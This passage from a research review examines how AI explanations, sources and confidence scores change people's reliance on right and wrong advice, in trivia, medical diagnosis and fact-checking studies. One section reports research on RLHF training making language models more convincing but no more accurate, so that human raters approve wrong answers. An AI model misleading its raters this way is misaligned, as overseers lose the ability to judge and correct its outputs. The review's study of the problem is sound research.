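| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Reliance rose by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones, though Kim and colleagues do not report that difference as significant. Taken at face value, these figures imply that explanations improve the average result when the AI is right more than about 30% of the time, so they improved it here even though they also increased overreliance.

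When the AI gave no explanation, participants followed its wrong answers more often than its right ones because of how the researchers chose the questions. They took odd facts from children's trivia books and kept only those that fewer than half the people in a pilot got right, so the wrong answer tended to sound more plausible. On ordinary questions, people would catch more mistakes on their own, and the projections for a better AI would change.

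Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51, so the explanations did little to help people tell good answers from bad. People were also less inclined to ask a follow-up question when the reply included an explanation. When the answer was right and had no sources, 71% wanted to ask one after a bare answer and 28% after an explained one. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports something similar for step-by-step reasoning into which researchers had inserted errors. People's trust in the model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

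Sources had a different effect, reducing reliance on wrong answers by 10 points and, if anything, increasing reliance on right ones. All the links in this experiment were real and relevant, which is not always true of links in commercial products. Sources also slowed people down, adding half a minute to the average of 0.89 minutes they spent on a wrong answer without an explanation. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When a wrong answer came with links, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, though more careful people may have been more likely to click.

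Whether to add an explanation to a sourced answer depends on how often the AI is right. Adding one gained 6.5 points when the AI was right and lost 8.7 when it was wrong, so explanations help overall if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. This favours explanations for most tools in use, though even the best display leaves people 16 points short of accepting every answer (last column of the table).

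Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts roughly half of the continent's people in Brazil. People still followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Some readers evidently check the reasoning when they can. But the contradictions arose by accident on three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

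In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that more persuasive explanations did not significantly reduce accuracy (p = 0.44). The team had predicted that they would, as one might expect if explanations work by persuasion. In the experiment, 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o supplied predictions, and its explanations were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Compared with the prediction alone, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but accuracy stayed about the same.

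Exploratory analyses, which were not part of the registered plan, suggested that the more persuasive texts slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Each explanation appeared word by word, and timing began only once it was complete, so any slowdown added to the time the text took to appear. These analyses need repeating before anyone relies on them.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models that grade other models' answers. Plausible explanations made them accept more right answers and more wrong ones, with no clear average change in their ability to distinguish the two. Empty text laid out like an explanation made them slightly more likely to reject an answer, so these models were persuaded by the content of the explanations rather than their mere presence. People may respond differently.

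### A "persuasion paradox", revised

Cohen and colleagues first reported their puzzle experiment in April 2026, with a bolder conclusion than in the current version of the paper. In that first version, they called the rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy a "persuasion paradox" and emphasized the low rate of recovery from wrong advice with written reasons, 16.2% compared with 37.5% with probabilities.

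The August 2026 revision keeps both percentages, but it reports a p-value of 0.055 for the differences across the groups and concludes that the value of each kind of support depends on the task. The change was warranted because the percentages rest on few cases. Each group had 20 people who saw four wrong recommendations each, so the two rates amount to 13 recoveries out of 80 and 30 out of 80. The researchers also selected a separate set of ten puzzles for each group, and the written reasons came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet while the probabilities came from a specialised puzzle-solving network. Some of the gap may therefore reflect which mistakes each group happened to see.

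The rise in confidence may also not have come from the explanations. Participants were looking at each puzzle for the third time when the explanation appeared, and a third look alone could make people more confident, as it might have done for the horse-race handicappers. A comparison group that looked again without an explanation would have shown whether the explanations made a difference.

The same team's LSAT experiment is the best evidence against a general paradox. People given written reasons from ChatGPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 72.5%, and recovered from 47.5% of wrong recommendations. They were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. The groups were small, but the gap in accuracy was large (p < 0.001 against every other group). The paper prints identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, so one set is probably a copying error.

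*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gave people LSAT questions with advice from a language model that was right half the time. Their accuracy rose from 36.0% to 46.1%. It would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it.

Cohen and colleagues first proposed that written reasons work on the LSAT and not on visual puzzles because words suit a verbal problem, whereas a reader has to translate a description of shapes and rows back into a picture. That is plausible, but the explanations also differed in form. On the LSAT, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on how each answer option related to the question, so a reader who doubted the recommended answer could immediately see the model's assessment of the alternatives. The LSAT result may therefore be due as much to covering every option as to using words.

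The probabilities also differed between the two tasks. The puzzle-solving network spread its probabilities widely when it was likely to be wrong, which warned people of possible errors. On the LSAT, ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether it was right or not, and people learned little from it. A confidence score is a strong alternative to an explanation, as it was in Bansal and colleagues' study, only when it is lower for the cases the model gets wrong.

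### Arguments for and against

A paragraph supporting an answer is weak evidence for it if the model would have written an equally good paragraph for a different answer. Two-sided explanations try to address this by also giving the case against the answer. Comparing the two arguments may help the reader even when neither is convincing alone.

Bansal and colleagues tried an early form of two-sided explanation. In one condition, they highlighted the words supporting the rival answer as well as those supporting the recommended one. In another, they showed the rival's case only when the AI's confidence was low. As intended, the second version made people agree with the AI less often on those low-confidence cases, but it didn't raise their accuracy. People who doubt an answer still have to find a better one. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*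 that two-sided explanations reduced overreliance among fact-checkers but did not significantly outperform a search engine.

The most direct test is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). To separate the explanation's effect from the user's own knowledge, the researchers recruited high-school graduates who could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems, which were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct, losing 25 cents of a bonus for every misjudgment.

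The five groups had 25 people each. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the long working text that the model generates before it answers, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The last two saw explanations that a second model wrote afterwards. The fourth group's explanations argued that the answer was correct, and the fifth group's gave reasons for and against it.

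| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Accuracy of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. The one-sided explanations partly fit this description, because they raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. The traces don't fit it. People who saw them accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. They judged as accurately as the two-sided group and were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones,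 though the two groups differed in how readily they accepted answers.

The trace may have helped by being hard to read. Participants found it helpful in 56.5% of cases, the lowest share for any explanation. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and most of the answers in those cases were wrong. A rambling trace seems to have worked as a warning sign, like the contradictions in Theta's replies, and a tidy summary may remove some of that warning.

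All these differences are small for the size of the study. The gap between "nothing" and "reasons for and against" was 7 points. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance alone would produce a gap of at least 7 points about three times in ten, even if two groups behaved identically. The paper reports no significance tests on its main results. Every group also scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing.

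The idea behind two-sided explanations still makes sense, and Palod and colleagues compare it to peer review, where an editor weighs a referee's reasons for accepting a paper against the reasons for rejecting it. In one of their examples, a model solved an integral correctly. The argument for the answer gave the solution in steps. The argument against it listed errors that someone might have made, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong, but none that the model had made. A reader who cannot do calculus might still notice that the objections are all hypothetical. If the answer had been wrong, the argument against it might have identified a real mistake.

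That depends on the model finding the mistake. If it can't, the arguments for and against the answer will be equally vague, and the reader will learn only that the answer could be wrong. Arguing against every answer could then make people reject more good advice along with the bad. In this experiment, though, people accepted 57.3% of answers overall, both with two-sided explanations and with none. Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones lowered acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 11. On these figures, one-sided explanations give better results when the AI is right more than about 64% of the time. Two-sided explanations are therefore most useful when the AI is unreliable or when accepting a wrong answer would be especially harmful.

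The result is also limited because participants could not check the answers, whereas one of the main uses of an explanation is to help a competent person verify an answer quickly. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Among those who said they could not, or could only with more time, two-sided explanations gave higher accuracy than the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer at once, people shown only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, and people shown both sides did so 61.5% of the time. These figures are rough, because few participants can have been in that group, but some knowledgeable people may reject a right answer after reading a case against it.

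## Medical diagnosis: the same explanation helps some users and misleads others

Participants in the exam-question experiment had roughly the same knowledge of the subject. Users of medical AI vary far more in what they know. A patient may photograph a mole and ask an app about it, and a dermatologist may run similar software in a clinic. If both read that the mole has an irregular border, only the dermatologist can tell whether it is irregular enough to matter.

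*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same four kinds of AI display on members of the public and primary care doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. The detailed figures below come from the preprint. Its two main results for the public match the rounded figures lead author Orson Xu gives in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.

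### Moles, rashes and four displays

The 623 members of the public had no medical background. After a short lesson on melanoma, each person classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 (83.3%), close to its accuracy on a larger set of test images.

The 153 doctors had a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, pityriasis rosea (a rash) or a rare skin lymphoma. The researchers chose images so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time. On the full test set, the AI's average accuracy across these four diseases was 48%.

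The plain display showed the model's prediction and its confidence. The other versions added a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or written reasons. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to a human-first or an AI-first order.

A separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, wrote the reasons. The researchers gave it each photograph and the diagnosis, and asked it to explain the diagnosis in short bullet points, whether or not the diagnosis was correct. GPT-4V had no information about how the first model had reached its answer, so its explanations could only support that answer, like the one-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

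The team collected its data between March and September 2024, and GPT-4V is now an old model. Newer models may produce more convincing reasons, or may be better at detecting when a diagnosis doesn't fit the picture. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

### Lay people: larger gains and larger losses

Members of the public were right 69.7% of the time without help and 75.8% of the time with the AI, which was right 83.3% of the time on its own. Nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points, meaning fewer false alarms. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which is well within chance, so the AI did not measurably help people recognise cancer.

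The first three columns below show how much each display changed people's accuracy compared with their unaided answers, in percentage points. The last column applies the same changes to an AI that is right half the time.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall, AI right 83.3% | Overall, AI right 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | −3.0 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
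| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | −3.1 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | −3.9 |

The use-time value of the written reasons is the difference between the bottom row and the top one. They added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong, which gives this break-even accuracy:

6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5) = 0.575, or about 58%

The AI in the experiment was well above that level. It was right five times as often as it was wrong, so the smaller gain outweighed the larger loss:

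0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5 = 2.9 points

That overall advantage could still be due to chance (p = 0.10), and neither the gain on right advice nor the extra loss on wrong advice is significant on its own. The firmest result is that written reasons made people's accuracy depend more on whether the AI was right, widening the gap between accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice by 11.3 points (p = 0.03).

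The accuracy below which advice does harm matters more in practice than the 58% mark. For these users, it is about 63% for the plain prediction and about 61% for a prediction with written reasons. An AI close to 58% should not be advising them at all, however it presents its answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong advice hurt people more than right advice helped them, and that the overall gain came from having a very good model.

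The losses are larger than the gains partly because people started out right about 70% of the time, so they had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If that rate was the same whether the AI was right or wrong, people shown the plain prediction corrected about 28% of their mistakes and gave up about 21% of their right answers. With written reasons, those shares rose to about 44% and 30%. By this rough estimate, people were somewhat more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one, but not by enough to offset the larger number of right answers.

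In every row of the table, people lost 1.6 to 1.7 points when the advice was wrong for each point they gained when it was right. The displays therefore seem to differ mainly in how strongly they influenced people to follow the advice, and little in how well they helped people decide when to follow it.

Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness, but agreed only moderately. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, members of the public still gained about 9 points more from written reasons than from similar images, and 11 or 12 more than from heat maps. Zewe reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

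When the AI was wrong, GPT-4V was more likely to apply a real warning sign too broadly than to invent features that weren't in the photograph, which it rarely did. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half." A reader checking the photograph may well agree, because many harmless moles are slightly lopsided. Deciding how much asymmetry is suspicious takes experience that a short lesson can't provide.

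*Fool Me Once?* (2024) found a similar effect among 85 doctors and medical students who read chest X-rays with written explanations, visual ones, both or neither. Written explanations led to overreliance. Explanations helped when their accuracy matched that of the advice. People performed worse when a correct recommendation came with an error-filled explanation. They also performed worse when a wrong recommendation came with an accurate explanation, which led them to agree with the AI.

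### Primary care doctors: resistance, or little to lose?

Without AI help, the doctors named the right disease as their first choice in 11.5% of cases. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors relied on their own training and resisted bad advice.

The doctors may well have done so, but accuracy is a weak test of it. Wrong advice could lower the public's accuracy by up to 70 percentage points, but doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so theirs could fall by only about 11.5. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice with no change in accuracy. Counting how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test.

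The plain prediction gave the largest average gain among doctors:

| Shown with the prediction | Gain in doctors' first-choice accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 25.8 points |
| Heat map | 21.6 points |
| Similar images | 21.0 points |
| Written reasons | 17.7 points |

Clinicians performed best on average with no explanation, as Zewe reports, but the 8.1-point gap between the plain prediction and the written reasons is not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4, so the data are consistent with anything from serious harm to a small benefit. Each display had fewer than 40 doctors, split between the two orders of advice.

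If the gap is real, it came from cases where the AI was right. In those cases, doctors gained 10 points less with written reasons than with the plain prediction (p = 0.11). They may have found something to disagree with in the reasons and so rejected some correct diagnoses. That would be underreliance, the opposite of what happened with the public.

Written reasons did seem to make doctors' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written reasons. This could be useful in a clinic, because a doctor who knows which diagnoses are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a specialist.

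Part of that rise may have come from the recommendation itself, since the comparison is with no AI. Comparing the displays with each other when the AI was wrong is more informative. In those cases, the other displays weakened the match between doctors' confidence and accuracy, but written reasons did not (p = 0.01). Among the public, written reasons did weaken it when the AI was wrong.

Xu and colleagues suggest that doctors thought harder about each case because they were wary of the written reasons, but they didn't measure how hard anyone thought. A related account in Columbia's article is that doctors check the explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users treat it as part of the evidence.

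### Comparing doctors with students

The public and the doctors did different tasks, so their results could differ because of the task as much as because of expertise. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

One of the measures behind that comparison mixes up following the AI with not knowing the answer. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were wrong on every case where the AI was wrong. The deferential share was 6.7 points higher among students than among doctors, and 7.3 points higher among people who knew less about skin disease. But each participant saw only two or three wrong recommendations. A doctor with the average unaided accuracy of 11.5% who ignored the AI completely would have a 78% chance of getting two such cases wrong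 and being counted as deferential.

The same problem affects the finding that deferential users were less accurate to begin with. Among the public, their unaided accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. People who make more mistakes are more likely to get any two cases wrong, so some difference would appear even if everyone ignored the AI. Xu and colleagues argue that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead, which is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

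*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 257 medical students. As in other studies, explanations raised the students' accuracy when the AI was right, by 6.3 percentage points, and lowered it when the AI was wrong, by 4.9 points. The AI was right 73% of the time, so these figures imply an overall gain of about 3.3 points. They also imply that explanations would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. The students treated the AI with explanations as if it were 15.2 points more accurate than it was.

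Another draft of the same study, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which raises the break-even accuracy to about 52% and lowers the overall gain to about 1.9 points. Both drafts report a net benefit at the AI's actual accuracy, but its size evidently depends on how the team analysed the data.

Khanna and colleagues also report that expertise may not always protect users from misleading explanations. Explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to competent participants who were appropriately unsure of themselves, whose accuracy fell by 12.4 points. Overconfident novices benefited most, with a net gain of 9.9 points.

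One possible reason is that competent people have more right answers to lose. Suppose a novice is right on 40% of cases and an expert on 80%, and a persuasive explanation makes each abandon a quarter of their right answers when the AI is wrong. In those cases, the novice's accuracy falls by 10 percentage points and the expert's by 20, although both are equally easy to persuade. The expert also makes fewer mistakes that good advice could correct. To benefit from the same explanation, an expert therefore needs either a more accurate AI or better judgement about when to follow it.

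The hard task in Xu and colleagues' study had the opposite effect, because even experienced doctors started with few right answers that they could change to wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues' keeping ratio would compare experts with novices more fairly.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. However, a trial of that size could easily miss a gain of a few points, and Khanna and colleagues found one with more than twice as many students. If correct explanations really had no benefit, no level of AI accuracy short of perfection would justify giving explanations to beginners.

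### Seeing the advice first

In Xu and colleagues' study, people in the AI-first group saw each case again with the advice hidden and could change their answers. Their final answers were about as accurate as those of the human-first group, both among the public (p = 0.65) and among doctors (p = 0.57).

Seeing the AI's advice first did seem to make people more deferential. The deferential share was 8.4 points higher on average among the public and 19 points higher among doctors who saw written reasons. Columbia DBMI describes this as the weak point in doctors' resistance. But neither increase was statistically significant, and both use the flawed measure of deference.

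The idea has better support from Fogliato and colleagues, who found that veterinary radiologists agreed less with an AI after recording their own provisional diagnosis. Xu and colleagues recommend this human-first order for clinics. Their data show no loss of final accuracy from it, but no clear benefit either.

### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

A heat map can sometimes reveal what is wrong with a model, though GPT-4V's reasons could hardly have done so. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether hospital clinicians would notice when a heat map revealed a problem.

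The researchers deliberately gave some clinicians advice from biased models. The explanations showed the bias by highlighting parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, biased models' predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding explanations did not help them recover the loss.

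The study is several years old and its models were designed to fail, so the 11.3 points are a poor guide to how much harm a current hospital tool would do. Its result for explanations is more likely to still hold. Professionals did not effectively use the heat maps, which gave them good reason to overrule the model.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes one way a heat map can mislead doctors. The map shows which part of the image influenced the model's diagnosis, but not which feature in that part mattered. A doctor who sees something medically relevant in the highlighted area will assume that the model used it too, when the model may have relied on a ruler or a pen mark on the skin.

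### Dermatologists and named features

Chanda and colleagues tried to close that gap by building the explanation into the model. Their system looks for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots near the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It names each feature on the screen and outlines where it is. Unlike GPT-4V's bullet points, this list is part of how the system reaches its answer.

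The 116 clinicians in the study first diagnosed images without AI, then with the AI's predictions, and finally with predictions and explanations. Their accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with predictions and then to 73.2% with explanations. The second increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.34).

Explanations had a much clearer effect on trust and confidence. Clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions was 17.5% higher with explanations than with predictions alone, and their confidence in their own diagnoses was 12.3% higher. They had already judged the same images with only the AI's predictions, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the images a second time, as it may have for Cohen and colleagues' puzzle solvers.

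The added trust was also poorly targeted. In the final phase, the system showed clinicians whether its prediction was certain. Their average trust was 6.95 for certain predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Agreement with the AI rose by 2.4 points overall (p = 0.009). On cases where the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this increase could be due to chance.

More experienced clinicians gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). People who rarely used a dermatoscope, the magnifier doctors use to examine moles, did better than any other group when they saw predictions without explanations, and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. A list of technical features may mean little to someone who can't confirm that they are there. These subgroups were small, but the result fits the idea that an explanation is useful only to a reader who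 can check it.

Chanda and colleagues' later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find that explanations improved accuracy. The 76 dermatologists were right 82.7% of the time with explanations and 79.9% of the time with predictions alone (p = 0.013). Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

A true benefit of 1 or 2 points would fit both results, so they conflict less than they seem to. The ranges estimated from the p-values run from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 3 in the 2024 study, and from a gain of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 5 in the 2025 study. A benefit of 1 or 2 points could be useful in cancer diagnosis, but it is small compared with the 6 points that the predictions alone added in the 2024 study.

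### Radiologists: a diagnosis, a ranked list or step-by-step reasoning

The most favourable result for written reasons among specialists comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each worked through 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

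One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct any errors in the output.

The table shows GPT-4's own accuracy, the radiologists' gain over the group without AI, and how often the radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis. For the ranked list, the accuracy and follow rates refer to the first diagnosis listed. The ranges reflect whether the explanation was right or wrong.

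| Form of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over no AI | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a significant gain. It was also 7.2 points better than the single diagnosis (p = 0.04) and 9.7 points better than the ranked list (p = 0.004).

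Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow GPT-4 and when to overrule it. That fits the comparison with the ranked list, but it fits the comparison with the single diagnosis less well, because radiologists in those two groups followed wrong advice about equally often. Step-by-step reasoning may instead have made them more willing to accept correct advice.

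Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also gave radiologists more correct advice to accept, because it changed the diagnoses as well as the explanations. GPT-4 got one more case right out of 20 than it did when it gave a single diagnosis. Each case is worth 5 percentage points, and radiologists followed correct diagnoses about nine times in ten, so that one case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

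The team tried to remove this difference in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and step-by-step reasoning still did better than the single diagnosis (p = 0.016). Second, they looked only at the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three forms. Accuracy on these cases was 89.6% with the single diagnosis, 95.8% with the ranked list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant effect. As the researchers point out, this second check leaves out cases where the advice could have made the most difference. Still, it comes closest in the study to changing the explanation while keeping the recommendation the same.

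The ranked list did worse than one might expect from Cohen and colleagues' law-school questions, where comments on every answer option seemed to help. A multiple-choice test always includes the right answer, but GPT-4's list of five left it out in 20% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages people from considering other possibilities. They cite older research in which people tended to overlook missing branches in fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure.

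The radiologists' results give some support to the idea that experts can resist bad advice. In two of the three groups, they rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses. This is a direct count of their responses to the advice, not a change in accuracy. But the ranked list led similarly trained radiologists to follow most of the wrong diagnoses, so expertise alone did not protect them from a poor format. In every group, radiologists with AI scored lower than GPT-4 alone.

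Explanations also take time. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024), people deciding whether to refer patients for suspected glaucoma were 20% faster, by median time, with the AI's prediction than without AI. Adding either of two kinds of explanation removed about 70% of that saving. People's accuracy was 58% with the prediction alone and 60% or 62% with explanations, which was not a significant difference. The AI on its own was right 80% of the time.

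## Fact-checking a chatbot: evidence compared with verdicts

In the medical experiments, every explanation came with the AI's diagnosis. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to check facts in a chatbot's answers. Some of the displays they tested hid the AI's verdict and showed only the evidence it had found.

### Why AI developers need human judges

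Developers use human ratings to train language models as well as to test them. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a sample of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then adjust the first model so that the second predicts higher ratings for its answers. If raters regularly approve a certain kind of mistake, training rewards it and can make it more common.

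A wrong answer can look right, especially to a rater who is short of time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training on human feedback made models more convincing but no more accurate. On reading questions, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the training code. They re-examined only one of the original setups, where training greatly improved the model's accuracy once the bugs were fixed. The risk is still plausible, but the 2024 experiment is weak evidence for it.

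Showing raters an AI's verdict might help them catch more mistakes. But if they copy it, their ratings add nothing to what the developers could have got from the AI alone, and the AI's mistakes appear to have a person's approval. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that such feedback could still reward incorrect or unsafe behaviour.

Copying a model's suggestions can also distort tests of that model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes a study in which 410 people labelled quotes from community conversations by theme. Without suggestions, the labels that most people chose had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's. When people could see GPT-4's labels, the overlap was 81% to 87%. When the researchers graded GPT-4 against the human labels on a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and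 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same both times. The themes were partly a matter of opinion, so some of the changed labels may have been improvements, but the higher score can't show which. Reviewing suggestions did not save time.

### Sentences from Gemini and an AI to check them

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical example, a user asks why some lakes are green, Gemini's answer cites phosphorus and nitrogen as the cause, and the rater judges whether the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" is accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers took the majority label as correct.

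The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out exact quotes, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors, and took the most common verdict, which was right 87.7% of the time.

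The human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and the team did not select them for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web. In the first round, 475 people working without AI were right 75.1% of the time on average. Taking the majority vote of several raters on each sentence raised this to 80.6%, still below the AI's accuracy.

### Dividing the cases by AI confidence

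The AI was more accurate than people, so the team asked people to review only the sentences on which the AI was unsure. The team measured the AI's confidence by how often its runs agreed. If 20 of 33 usable runs reached the same verdict, for example, confidence was about 61%. They accepted the AI's verdict when confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote for the rest.

That left people with 280 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and people on 71.3% (p = 0.006). The published figures imply that the AI was right on about 92.3% of the other 1,638, which gives the accuracy of the combined system:

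(1,638 × 92.3% + 280 × 71.3%) ÷ 1,918 = 89.3%

The combined system beat the AI alone by 1.6 points (p = 0.012). It achieved this complementary performance without any explanation, since neither the people nor the AI saw the other's work. Even if the raters had judged all 280 sentences correctly, the combined system would have scored only about 93.5%, because they never saw the sentences on which the AI was confident and wrong.

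The team chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which it reported the result, which tends to make a method look better than it is. A range of other cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone, so this choice probably does not account for the whole gain.

A bigger worry is that the method works only if the AI is usually less confident when it is wrong. This was a problem in two broader projects later led by Rishub Jain, joint first author of the DeepMind paper. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini on questions from eight sources, including science exams, long reading passages and tests of spotting deception. The model's confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, and dividing the cases raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

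Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, the joint answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than those of the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone, but the confidence scores did not reliably show when to believe the people.

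### Ten conditions, from search results to debate

In the second round, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences on which it was unsure, even though it was less accurate than they were. They divided raters into ten groups with no overlap, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. The other nine saw different parts of the AI's work, always with a warning that it could be misleading:

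- **Search results:** the AI's search queries, with links and short extracts from the pages it found.
- **Evidence:** the quotes the AI had selected, with links, as well as the search results.
- **Reasoning, verdict and confidence:** six displays that combined these in different ways, from the verdict alone to the AI's full output. The reasoning explained each claim and always came with the evidence.
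- **Debate:** two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, without confidence scores.

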